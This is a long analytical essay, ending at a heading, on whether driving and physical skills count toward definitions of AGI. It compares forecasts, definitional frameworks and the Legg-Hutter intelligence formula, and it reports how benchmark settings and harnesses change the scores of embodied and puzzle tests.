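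Intelligence test scores are loosely linked to road safety. Researchers who followed about a million Swedish men after military service found that those with lower intelligence scores were more likely to be hospitalised later with road injuries. Income, alcohol, and the kinds of roads and vehicles people use probably explain part of this difference. Among older drivers, some of the better predictors of crashes are narrow tests of visual attention, such as tests of how quickly a person notices something at the edge of their view while concentrating on the centre.

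Age differences in driving safety also suggest that driving doesn't depend mainly on raw mental ability. Performance on tests of quick reasoning tends to peak in early adulthood, yet the youngest drivers are far more likely per mile to die or be seriously injured than those in their late fifties. At that young age, experience and risk-taking matter much more than quick thinking.

Crash records are also a crude measure of skill. At a rate of one police-reportable crash every 246,000 miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would have one about every 25 years. Over a few years, most drivers, good or mediocre, have no crashes, so luck hides much of any relationship between intelligence and driving skill.

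A weak correlation between intelligence and driving ability among licensed drivers doesn't show that driving takes little intelligence. Nearly everyone who gets a licence already understands signs, other people's intentions and the consequences of a collision. If driving requires a certain level of understanding and almost all adults exceed it, differences in their understanding will have little effect on how well they drive. We therefore can't infer from the human evidence whether a machine well below that level could drive.

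### Can engineers solve driving without intelligence?

Chollet told Fridman, "I don't think driving is that much of a test of intelligence", which follows from his view of intelligence as learning efficiency. With unlimited training data, a neural network could learn to drive by becoming something close to a lookup table of recorded situations and responses. But it is hard to collect enough data to cover the long tail, the very large number of situations that each occur very rarely.

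He considered this plan inefficient, citing a Google study in which about 30 million road situations were not enough to train a good driving model. He preferred to use neural networks for perception and have engineers write an explicit model of the car's surroundings. Such a car would handle new situations sooner, but the credit would belong to the engineers, whose understanding was built into the program.

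In 2020, Chollet thought a system that relied purely on learning could probably reach Level 4 but not Level 5. Level 4 has since arrived. He said even Level 5 would not show "intelligence of any generality at all". To find out how intelligent a Level 5 driver was, he would ask it to learn to pilot a commercial airliner and measure how much data and human help it needed.

Fridman objected that driving keeps producing new situations, perhaps one a month, so a car that copes with all of them must be able to handle novelty. Chollet replied that with enough data, truly new situations become very rare. Both could be right. A car might handle a strange event because its training included something similar or because it worked out what to do, and its driving record would look the same either way. The difference would show only in conditions its developers had not prepared for.

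His own example is a person who learned to drive in Silicon Valley and rents a car in Tokyo. People there drive on the other side of the road, the signs are different and the roads are narrower, yet an average driver can manage immediately. Waymo, by contrast, began in Tokyo in 2025 by collecting data with people at the wheel. This doesn't prove that its cars would have failed, since a cautious company would do the same even with a very adaptable system.

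### Self-driving as a forecast of general AI

In a 2023 online debate, forecasters who thought general AI very unlikely within 20 years cited self-driving as part of their case. They said that cars were learning to drive more slowly than teenagers despite massive investment, so early general AIs might also need a long time to learn some jobs, particularly those for which nobody could afford billions of dollars' worth of data.

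A critic replied that they were counting the same evidence more than once. They had already argued that today's algorithms were inadequate and today's computers too weak. Either problem alone would explain why driving was hard, so slow progress on driving could not also be evidence of a further obstacle. The objection is sound, because a delay with several possible causes is weak evidence for any one of them.

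The critic also used driving to challenge the forecasters' estimate of computing power, which supposed that matching the brain might take 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. If driving uses 1% of the brain, it should need at least 10<sup>18</sup>, but self-driving cars were running on about 10<sup>14</sup>, or 10,000 times less. The forecasters replied that their range was wide enough to include 10<sup>14</sup>, and that the cars were still worse than people at handling crowded car parks, unmapped routes, snow and unusual signs. They suggested that robust driving might take 10% of the brain and brittle driving only 0.1%.

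Three years later the critic's argument looks stronger. Driverless taxis now have far fewer injury crashes than average drivers in the cities they serve, and if their computers still run at close to 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the forecasters' central estimate for driving was much too high. But the cars' weaknesses outside familiar conditions remain, so the forecasters' distinction between robust and brittle driving is still partly justified. Moravec thought a whole human brain would also need about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second.

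Neither optimists nor sceptics had predicted the timing very well. The critic admitted that in 2017 he had expected the public to be able to hail self-driving taxis in 10 to 20 American cities by mid-2023. The actual number was zero or one. Brooks correctly predicted that there would be no Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020 and that driverless taxis would operate only in selected areas, as Waymo's do. But he also expected driverless cars to depend on modified roads, and Waymo's taxis use ordinary streets.

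After 2023, the city-by-city spread of robotaxis was a badly misleading gauge of progress in AI generally. By 2026, the best models could complete software tasks that would take a skilled human 16 hours or more, up from a few minutes. The models improved through larger general training, while the cars improved through fleets, maps and years of work on rare failures.

The forecasters had at least said what would change their minds. If self-driving taxis were common across the US by 2030 but rare elsewhere, they would not revise their view. If cars learned to drive quickly in new places with new signs and rules, so that services spread rapidly across many countries, they would take it as strong evidence that general AI was closer. The speed of this learning is a better indicator than the number of taxis or their crash rate, because it reflects how much a system has to be taught each time its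 surroundings change. So far Waymo has had to prepare for each new city first, and its cars have not come close to adapting in the way the forecasters described.

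## Do definitions of human-level AI count physical skills?

Slow progress on driving is evidence about artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if AGI has to be able to drive, and definitions disagree about that. *Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, compares nine definitions of AGI and related ideas. One comes from the 1997 article on military technology in which Mark Gubrud first used the term. It describes systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence, which must include driving lorries. Most of the other definitions concern only mental work. One exception is a list of five tests by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which includes working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen and so requires a robot.

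### Leaving the body out

Morris and colleagues propose their own scheme, Levels of AGI, and cite the SAE levels of driving automation as a precedent. They rate a system by how well it performs, from "emerging" to "superhuman", and by whether it is narrow or general. A "competent" AGI must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, meaning non-physical ones. They hold that physical abilities make a system more general but are not required for AGI.

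"Levels of AGI" gives several reasons for not requiring physical skills. Most existing definitions focus on non-physical tasks, and the physical abilities of AI systems seem to lag behind their other abilities. The paper accepts that a system might need a body to learn enough about the world to do some cognitive tasks, but the body would then be a means of reaching AGI, not part of the definition. This last point is reasonable, but the lag is a poor reason to leave physical skills out, because it is exactly what LeCun complains about.

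The scheme reflects part of his complaint, since it requires a general system to be able to learn new skills. But Morris and colleagues say that a fully self-driving car (SAE Level 5) would probably count as narrow AI at the "exceptional" or "superhuman" level, so by their definition the lack of such a car has no bearing on whether AGI exists.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer reason for leaving out physical skills. It defines an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It excludes motor skills and touch in order to test the mind itself, not the quality of its sensors and motors. Marcus co-wrote the paper, although his own kitchen test does not fit its definition.

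Their reason is a good one for a robot whose fingers are too clumsy to hold a screw. It is less convincing for driving, because modern cars already have motors that respond to electronic commands, and cameras are cheap. When language models drove a Corolla in DrivingBench, their main problem was misjudging which side of the cones to take, an error that is as much cognitive as physical. It is also unclear whether driving a simulated car with a keyboard would count as a physical task.

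Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the 16 broad abilities in a version of the model by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who is also an author of the AGI definition. They include touch, the sense of one's own movements, psychomotor ability and psychomotor speed. The AGI definition omits these abilities even though the model includes them, so the omission was a decision about what AGI should mean.

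"A Definition of AGI" scores AI systems in ten areas, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. Several areas overlap with driving. Visual processing includes scanning a complex scene, speed includes reaction times and how quickly the system can move a pointer, and long-term memory storage includes learning a procedure and retaining it. GPT-5 got all 10 points for mathematics, but only 4 for vision, 3 for speed and none for long-term memory storage.

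If the researchers had added motor skills as an eleventh area of equal weight and GPT-5 had scored zero on it, its total would have fallen only from 57% to 52% (57 out of 110). However, no system could then reach 100% without motor skills. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, notes that the definition already requires parity across all ten existing areas, so the systems tested in 2025 do not pass, however good they are at mathematics.

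In 2026, Google DeepMind moved some way towards counting physical skills. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which shares three authors with *Levels of AGI*, divides cognition into ten faculties. One of them, generation, covers every kind of output, including motor control, which the framework defines as the ability to control a body or robotic actuators. The first version leaves out touch, smell and the sense of temperature because it is unclear how much these matter for intelligent behaviour. The researchers also recommend measuring response speed separately, giving the example of a self-driving car that must identify hazards quickly as well as correctly.

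Under the ten-faculty framework, a system that lags behind people in even one faculty clearly does not match the generality of human intelligence. But motor control is only part of one faculty, generation, so a system without it might still do well enough on that faculty overall.

Tests of language models rarely address whether human-level intelligence includes physical skills. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes, researchers usually run models on collections of benchmarks such as MMLU, GPQA and sets of mathematics and coding problems, all of which are language tasks, and treat the results as evidence for or against general intelligence.

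### Definitions based on work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The wording neither includes nor excludes physical work, and much valuable work is physical. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robots, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence, since it came three years after the charter and may only reflect what the company thought it could achieve soon.

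Because the charter's definition uses the word "most", a system could satisfy it without doing any physical jobs if those jobs account for less than half of economic value. If they account for more than half, the system would have to do some of them, and driving would be an obvious candidate. Whether the charter requires physical skills therefore depends on how economists classify jobs that mix physical and non-physical work, such as nursing or running a shop.

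The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future of AI, explicitly excludes physical work from its definition of AGI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines an AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

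The institute gives no reason for the restriction in its summary, but one effect is to limit the question to software, so forecasters don't have to guess when factories will build enough robots. The restriction applies both to occupations and to the tasks within them. An estate agent's job probably counts as non-physical, for example, but the system would not have to do its physical tasks, such as driving to a house.

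In every other respect, this definition is much more demanding than OpenAI's. A system that beat the best lawyers, programmers and accountants but was average at one office job would not meet it.

### A model car and a video game

Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast future events, has two long-running questions about AGI with more concrete criteria, one about "weakly general" AI and the other about the "first general AI system". *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* describes both.

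The "weakly general" question has no robotics task. Among other things, the system must score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions test, using only images of the exam pages. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, using only the screen and the standard controls, in less than the equivalent of 100 hours of human play.

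The game is an embodied task in a simulated world, and the system may practice for only a hundred hours. Definitions of AGI rarely set such a limit. A hundred hours is more than the 67 that British learner drivers used to average, but it is the same order of magnitude. In this respect, the easier Metaculus question is closer to LeCun's idea of intelligence than the harder one, which includes a robotics task but doesn't limit how long the robot may train for it.

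That robotics task is to build a model car. According to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another site, the system must be able to autonomously assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions that a person could read, "when equipped with appropriate actuators". Metaculus thus assumes good hardware and tests what the system does with it, while Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical tasks out so that bad hardware can't lower the score.

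Assembling a model Ferrari is very unlike driving. One successful demonstration is enough, nothing in the room moves unless the robot moves it, and a dropped wheel harms nobody. Self-driving cars could complete a single successful journey decades before they could carry passengers without a human driver, so a robot that assembles the model once may be a long way from doing so reliably.

The general-AI question has three other requirements, including high competence across diverse fields and a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify the machine.

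### Do physical tasks delay the forecast?

If forecasters thought the body was the main obstacle, definitions that include a physical task should have later dates.

| Question | Physical task | Other requirements include | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | None, but a video game | SAT mathematics | 23 August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Assembling a model car | Two-hour adversarial conversation, competency in many fields | October 2032 |
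| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | None | Outperforming top professionals in every non-physical occupation at limited cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The Metaculus dates come from its question list on 26 July 2026, when about 1,800 people had forecast the first question and about 1,900 the second. The institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, gave a median of 2047.

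Of the two Metaculus questions, the one with a robotics requirement has a forecast about four years later. That requirement could account for all of the gap or almost none of it, because the questions also differ in the length and difficulty of the conversation and in the range of knowledge they require.

The institute's question suggests that other parts of a definition can matter far more than whether it counts physical skills. The question excludes physical work, yet its median date is about 18 years later than the median for the Metaculus question with the model car. Outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every office occupation is much harder than doing well on a fixed list of tests, and the cost limit makes it harder still.

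The institute's date of 2050 is also different because it assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the panel gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an overall chance of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of answers from different people.

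The forecasters also differ, since anyone can forecast on Metaculus but the institute recruits its panel. The panel may be too cautious. Its median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, but METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. All three forecasts were made before GPT-6 Astra was released in September.

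Asking the same forecasters two versions of one question, identical except for a clause about physical work, would better test how much physical requirements affect forecasts. The difference between the dates would be the delay they expect from robotics. A version that required the system to drive in an unfamiliar city after 50 hours of practice would measure the delay they expect from LeCun's challenge in particular.

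### A formula that treats a road like an exam

All these definitions rely on a list of tasks that somebody chose. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid such a list by defining intelligence mathematically. Shane Legg is also an author of both DeepMind frameworks. He and Marcus Hutter collected definitions of intelligence by psychologists and condensed them into one idea, which is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

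Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

The agent, π, can be a person or a program. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. The environment, μ, is a rule that takes the history so far and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.

V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total can never exceed 1, so V is always between 0 and 1. An agent that misses early rewards while exploring may never recover them, so learning quickly helps.

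K(μ) is the complexity of the environment μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed theoretical computer called the reference machine. Each environment has a weight of 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, which halves with every extra bit of length. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments: a coin-guessing game that takes 5 bits to describe, an exam that takes 20 and a road that takes 25. These numbers are invented, and real exams and roads would take far more bits. The weights are 1/32 for the game, about 1 in a million for the exam and about 1 in 34 million for the road. An agent that is perfect at the exam and useless on the road gets 32 times as much credit as one with the opposite abilities, but both get very little compared with an agent that is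 good at guessing coins.

Legg and Hutter's formula has no separate category for physical skills. Driving is one possible environment, with camera images as observations, steering as actions and safe progress as reward. It therefore counts, provided that a computer could in principle simulate the physical world, and Legg and Hutter say there is currently no evidence that it couldn't.

The environments need unequal weights because there are infinitely many of them, and infinitely many equal weights can't add up to a finite total. The weights favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. After 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives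 58 next. An agent that prefers simple explanations will do well in simple environments, so the weights raise its score.

But the weights depend on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is to succeed there. Legg and Hutter's example is an enormously complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Similarly, a street with detailed shopfronts would count for less than the same street drawn in plain blocks, even if it were no harder to drive on. Unlike the weights in Chollet's formula, these weights also don't reflect how much people care about the task. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the emphasis on decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

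The measure rewards breadth above everything else. Legg and Hutter observe that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless without a lot of human help. A robotaxi has the same limitation. The best possible agent under the measure is AIXI, a theoretical design by Hutter that no computer can run exactly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by such an agent, because it starts with no knowledge of life on Earth, although Google's self-driving car would do worse than the agent in environments unrelated to driving.

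Nobody can calculate the score exactly either. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach the true value gradually, which makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test.

### Changing the reference machine

Some human judgement about the choice of tasks remains in the formula, because someone has to choose the reference machine, which is much like a programming language. If a language has a built-in command that simulates a road, the program for the road becomes very short. In the example above, the road might take 3 bits and the exam 22, because every other program would have to become slightly longer to make room for the new command. The road's weight would then be 1/8, and the good driver would get about half a million times as much credit as the good exam candidate.

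*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves how much an agent's score can depend on the weights given to different environments. In one environment, the agent's first action leads permanently either to "heaven", where the reward is always the maximum, or to "hell", where it is always zero. If this environment has 99.9% of the total weight, an agent that makes the right first move scores more than 0.999, while one that makes the wrong move scores less than 0.001, even if it would excel in every other environment.

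For any tiny number, some set of weights makes AIXI itself score below that number while other agents score almost 1. The construction uses only AIXI's first move, so it would work equally well against any other agent with a predictable first move.

Leike and Hutter can also give a bad agent a high score. They take any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow and give most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. An agent that follows the rule then scores as close to the maximum as they choose. One of their examples is an agent that does nothing.

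The choice of reference machine matters more in the intelligence formula than in sequence prediction. Switching machines changes the length of every program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two. In sequence prediction, this causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. In the intelligence formula, the bits are in the exponent, so a 20-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

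Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of "natural" that would exclude them. One could require that a short program translates between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard. They conclude that the score depends on the choice of machine.

Their theorems prove that someone could rig the measure, but not that two sensible choices of machine would rank a robotaxi and a language model differently. Any sensible choice would presumably rank the language model higher, because it can at least attempt a far wider range of tasks.

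### How much should driving weigh?

Practical definitions face the same problem on a smaller scale, because a single verdict requires a rule for combining different skills. Suppose a system scores 1.3 on language, where 1 is the human level, and 0.3 on driving. Both scores are invented. If driving has weight w and language has the rest, the average is

1.3 × (1 − w) + 0.3 × w = 1.3 − w

The score is above human level (1) only if the weight on driving, w, is less than 0.3. The same system scores 1.2 with a weight of 10% and 0.8 with a weight of 50%.

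The rule for combining the scores matters as much as the weights.

| Rule for "human-level" | When the system passes |
|---|---|
| More than half of the work, by weight, is at human level | Driving's weight is below 50% |
| The average is above 1 | Driving's weight is below 30% |
| The geometric mean is above 1 | Driving's weight is below about 18% |
| The average reaches 1 when no skill can score more than 1 | Never, if driving has any weight |
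| Every skill is at human level | Never, if driving is on the list |

OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" criterion resembles the first rule. The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so one very low score lowers the result more. Hendrycks and colleagues use the fourth rule. Each of their ten areas counts for at most 10% and AGI requires the full 100%, so excellent mathematics can't make up for a poor memory. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the last rule for occupations.

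Under the last two rules, weights make no difference, and all that matters is whether driving is on the list. Leaving out physical skills therefore has a large effect on the definitions of Hendrycks and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute. If they had included driving, a system that could do every office job would still fail until it could drive.

Averages have a different weakness because they can give the same label to very different machines. Waymo's injury crash rate is probably about a fifth of the human rate, so its robotaxi could get a driving score of 5, where 1 is human level. If its language score is 0, its average is 5 times driving's weight, which is above 1 whenever that weight is more than 20%. At a weight of 25%, the robotaxi, which can't read a contract, and the language model, which can't drive, would both be rated above human level.

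The score of 5 also depends on counting crashes. If the score counted miles driven without an injury crash, both Waymo and the average person would be above 99.99%, and Waymo's score would be almost exactly 1. Exam scores similarly depend on whether they count right or wrong answers. On GPQA Diamond, the best models answer about 95% of the questions correctly and OpenAI's experts about 70%, so the models give 1.4 times as many right answers but only a sixth as many wrong ones. If the invented system's language score were 6 instead of 1.3, its average would stay above human level until driving's weight reached 88%.

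Percentiles avoid this difficulty because a system beats the same share of people whether the examiner counts right or wrong answers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* uses percentiles and reports a separate result for each faculty instead of one total. But motor control and writing both belong to the faculty of generation, and the framework doesn't specify how to combine tasks within a faculty. Its users would still have to decide how much driving should count.

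## How do the environment and controls change the score?

A benchmark score depends on the test conditions as well as the system being tested. Researchers can measure how much the conditions matter by giving one system the same tasks several times and changing only what it can see, how it acts or whether the environment pauses while it chooses an action.

### One set of robot tasks, three settings

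In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues did this in November 2026 with coding agents that control simulated robots. A coding agent is a general-purpose language model in an application that lets it write and run programs, such as the Codex application that ran GPT-6 Astra in the DrivingBench car park.

The team assembled 1,156 tasks for 47 robots, from single arms to humanoids and drones. They adapted 745 of the tasks from existing robotics benchmarks and wrote the other 411. A robot may have to untie a knot, assemble IKEA furniture, put a tomato into a closed fridge or play badminton. A few tasks involve a racing car, but none involves traffic. The agent chooses whether to send the robot movements one at a time, write a program that produces them, or train a neural network to do so.

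Each task comes in up to three settings with the same starting scene, success rule and time limit (30 minutes to four hours).

| Setting | What the agent can observe | Resets | Does the world wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | Everything in the simulator, including the exact position of every object | Unlimited | Yes |
| Standard | The robot's cameras, depth readings and joint sensors | None in most tasks | Yes |
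| Realtime | As in Standard | As in Standard | No |

In the Privileged setting, the agent experiments in its own copy of the simulator and usually submits a recording of motor commands. A separate program replays the recording from the original starting scene, so the agent gains nothing by editing an object's position in its own copy.

Eight agents attempted a core set of 456 hard tasks. Of these, 391 have both a Privileged version, which gives the agent full access to the simulator, and a Standard version, which limits it to the robot's sensors. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest agent, solved 303 of the 391 tasks (77%) in the Privileged version but only 116 (30%) in the Standard version. It solved 191 tasks only in the Privileged version and four only in the Standard version. Kimi 3.1 Pro, a weaker model, solved 147 tasks in the Privileged version and 34 in the Standard version.

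In one task, a humanoid robot must head a ball ten times in a row. Four of the agents managed all ten headers when they could read the ball's exact position and retry without limit. When they had to find the ball in camera images and had only five resets, the same four managed five, four, two and one headers.

The core set leaves out tasks that the team judged easy and tasks that GPT-6 Luna, a model from Astra's family, solved in a trial run. This filtering is part of the reason both percentages are low. The difference between them is more informative because both come from the same 391 tasks.

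### Exact positions or second chances

Full access has two main advantages over the robot's sensors: it gives the agent the exact position and motion of every object, and it allows unlimited resets. To separate their effects, Wang and colleagues added one or both to the Standard version and ran Astra again.

| What Astra had | Share of the 391 tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The robot's sensors only | 28% |
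| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited resets | 53% |
| Sensors, exact state and unlimited resets | 68% |
| Full access to the simulator | 77% |

The first figure is slightly below the earlier 30% because these runs kept the clock going in tasks where timing is essential.

Resets helped more than perfect knowledge of the scene. Astra could save the simulator's state and return to it later, which let it repeat only the hard step under the same conditions. Two-thirds of its successes with resets came from an attempt that began at a saved point. The remaining gap between 68% and 77% may come from other features of full access, such as ready-made planning routines.

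Losing full access raised the failure rate most at steps that needed precision, such as fitting parts together or touching a moving object. Agents that reached a precise step failed it 22% of the time with full access and 56% with only the robot's sensors. At coarser steps, such as putting something into a container, the failure rate rose from 22% to 38%. When Claude Opus 5.5 tried to fit the front guard of a fan using only the sensors, it held the guard 36 to 39 degrees off the axis, although the fan tolerates only 5 degrees, and pushed until the whole fan moved.

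A second attempt may succeed by luck, so the team also reran the tests without either advantage, and hid the message that reports success. Of the 91 tests that Astra had originally failed at a precise step, it solved 19% in this rerun, 21% with exact positions and 36% with resets. At these steps, Astra needed to find out what happened when it pushed the parts, and knowing exactly where they were hardly helped.

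A robotaxi in traffic works under the conditions of the Realtime setting, with only its sensors, no resets and a world that keeps moving. A bar exam is closer to the Privileged setting, because all the facts of a case are on the page and a candidate can change an answer, though without being told whether the first one was right. Astra succeeded less than half as often when the conditions were more like those of a road, even though the tasks were the same. The conditions may therefore explain part of the difference between how language models do on exams and how they drive.

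### When the world keeps moving

Wang and colleagues ran 54 of the core tasks both with and without pauses. Astra solved 23 when the simulation waited for its commands and 17 when it did not. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 10 to 4, and Gemini 4 Argon from 15 to 5. Each agent had one attempt per test, so chance may explain part of these drops. However, the runs without pauses were lenient, because the team slowed some demanding simulations to a fraction of real speed, which gave the agents extra time to think.

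The agents controlled the robot differently in real time. In 61% of sampled Standard attempts, the agent sent a short movement, looked at the result and chose the next movement. In 97% of sampled Realtime attempts, it wrote a program to control the robot instead. In a badminton match that Astra won 11–4, its program found the shuttlecock with two cameras, predicted its flight and swung the racket. Astra revised the program whenever play paused.

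The models in DrivingBench could not write their own lane-keeping programs, because every steering command had to come from the model itself. An agent that could write one might have driven the Corolla much better. Its score would still reflect the model's abilities, but engineering skill as much as driving skill.

Tools mattered even more in a simulated football match, where the agent had to control two humanoid robots joint by joint. One version of the task supplied a graphics processor, a reinforcement learning library and an example of how to train a robot to walk. In the Standard and Realtime settings, agents trained a neural network in 17 of 20 attempts with these tools and won four matches, all using those networks. No agent won in 20 attempts without the tools. Astra won 10–8 with them and lost 3–13 without them. Testing only the version without tools would have suggested that these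 models can't play robot football.

The study compares the eight agents with one another, not with people, so Astra's 30% doesn't measure how close it is to human level. An ordinary adult could put a tomato in a fridge by hand but might do badly if they had to control a robot by typing joint angles. Some tasks may also be impossible in some settings, since 392 of the 1,156 have no reference solution.

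Almost all the results come from simulation. In a demonstration with a real robot arm, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had eight trials at guiding a metal loop along a bent wire without touching it. Astra covered an average of 65% of the wire in its first four trials and 94% in its last four, while Opus went from 35% to 62.5%. Each agent did only one series of trials, so the improvement may reflect learning or luck.

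### People and models in the same rooms

A human baseline is most useful when people use the same controls as the machine. *ESI-BENCH* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 3,081 questions about simulated rooms. Most are hard to answer from the starting position, such as whether a chestnut is inside a glass or behind it, or which of two vases is larger.

The 28 human participants and the models saw the same images and chose from the same list of actions, such as stepping forward, turning, picking something up or pouring. They could take up to 30 steps before answering. When exploring freely, people answered 75.3% of the questions correctly, Gemini 3.1 56.9% and GPT-5 51.6%. Newer models may do better.

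Hong and colleagues also asked the questions with the views chosen in advance. The size of the human lead changes a lot, for example with objects seen through transparent surfaces.

| Objects behind or inside something transparent | People | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed view | 41.3% | 30.3% | 44.0% |
| Free exploration | 93.6% | 66.1% | 52.3% |
| Views from a route known to reveal the answer | 97.2% | 96.3% | 88.0% |

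Gemini does slightly better than people when given one fixed view, and GPT-5 is almost as accurate as people when given a good set of views. People have a large lead only when each participant must decide where to look.

People were better than the models at finding views that could prove them wrong. They looked from several clearly different viewpoints in 72% of attempts, compared with 44% for Gemini and 39% for GPT-5. They changed their answer in 41% of attempts, compared with 19% for Gemini and 16% for GPT-5. The models tended to answer early and with high confidence. More steps would not have helped, at least for Gemini, whose accuracy barely changed beyond 30 steps.

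Some of the gap came from perception. When asked whether an object was real or a reflection in a mirror, people were right 94.9% of the time from a single view. GPT-5 was right 68.7% of the time, and only 73.7% with the best views.

Drivers also have to choose where to look, such as by leaning forward at a blind junction or checking a mirror before changing lane. Questions about recorded drives remove that choice because the footage is already fixed. A model that answers these questions as well as a person might still do much worse than a person in a closed-loop test.

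### Same model, different harness

Wang and colleagues also moved models between applications without changing the tasks. On the 456 Standard tests, Astra solved 34% in Codex, made by its own developer, and 22% in Claude Code, made by Anthropic. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 26% in Codex and 25% in Claude Code, so Astra scored higher than Opus in Codex but lower in Claude Code. Models from other companies reached each application through an extra piece of software, which may have contributed to the difference.

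Harnesses made an even larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games from the non-profit ARC Prize. Players must discover each game's rules and goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how few actions they need compared with people. In March 2026 the best models scored below 1%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Provider Adapter run cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

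According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting turned off, 34 points more than in the Standard harness with reasoning at the maximum. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, also from retaining reasoning and condensing conversations.

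Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges making this mistake in its own coverage. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%.

Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies because it treats them alike. The Provider Adapter is arguably better for comparing Astra with people, because human players remember their earlier reasoning, and a model that loses its own after each move is at a disadvantage.

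### Do puzzles favour human eyes?

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* states that people and AI received identical information, including the same opening instructions and list of available actions. Neither learned that this was an ARC test. Each person saw a game only once and had one attempt.

Critics reply that the same information can be much easier to use in one form than in another. People see the game as a coloured picture, while a model typically receives the same grid as numbers in text. A person playing from pages of numbers would probably do very badly. On this view, people's eyesight acts as a harness, and models are not given an equivalent.

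François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, answered this objection by half-seriously offering to make the conditions equal. Robots could come to the test centre and use a keyboard, mouse and screen like everyone else. He pointed out that this would be far harder for today's AI. A model that receives the test as text doesn't get the picture, but it also doesn't have to see the screen or press the keys.

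The choice of games also favoured people. ARC Prize removed or revised those that were too difficult, and at least two participants beat each game that remained. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that an average person would score 100%. In *momom2's shortform*, a forum user estimates from ARC Prize's graphs that the average would be between 40% and 80%, and complains that the scoring rule hides superhuman performance. If the estimate is right, Astra is roughly average in the Standard harness and far above average in the Provider Adapter.

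These objections were a better explanation for low scores in March than they are now. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so any advantage from human eyesight was not enough to keep people ahead.

### Roads built for people

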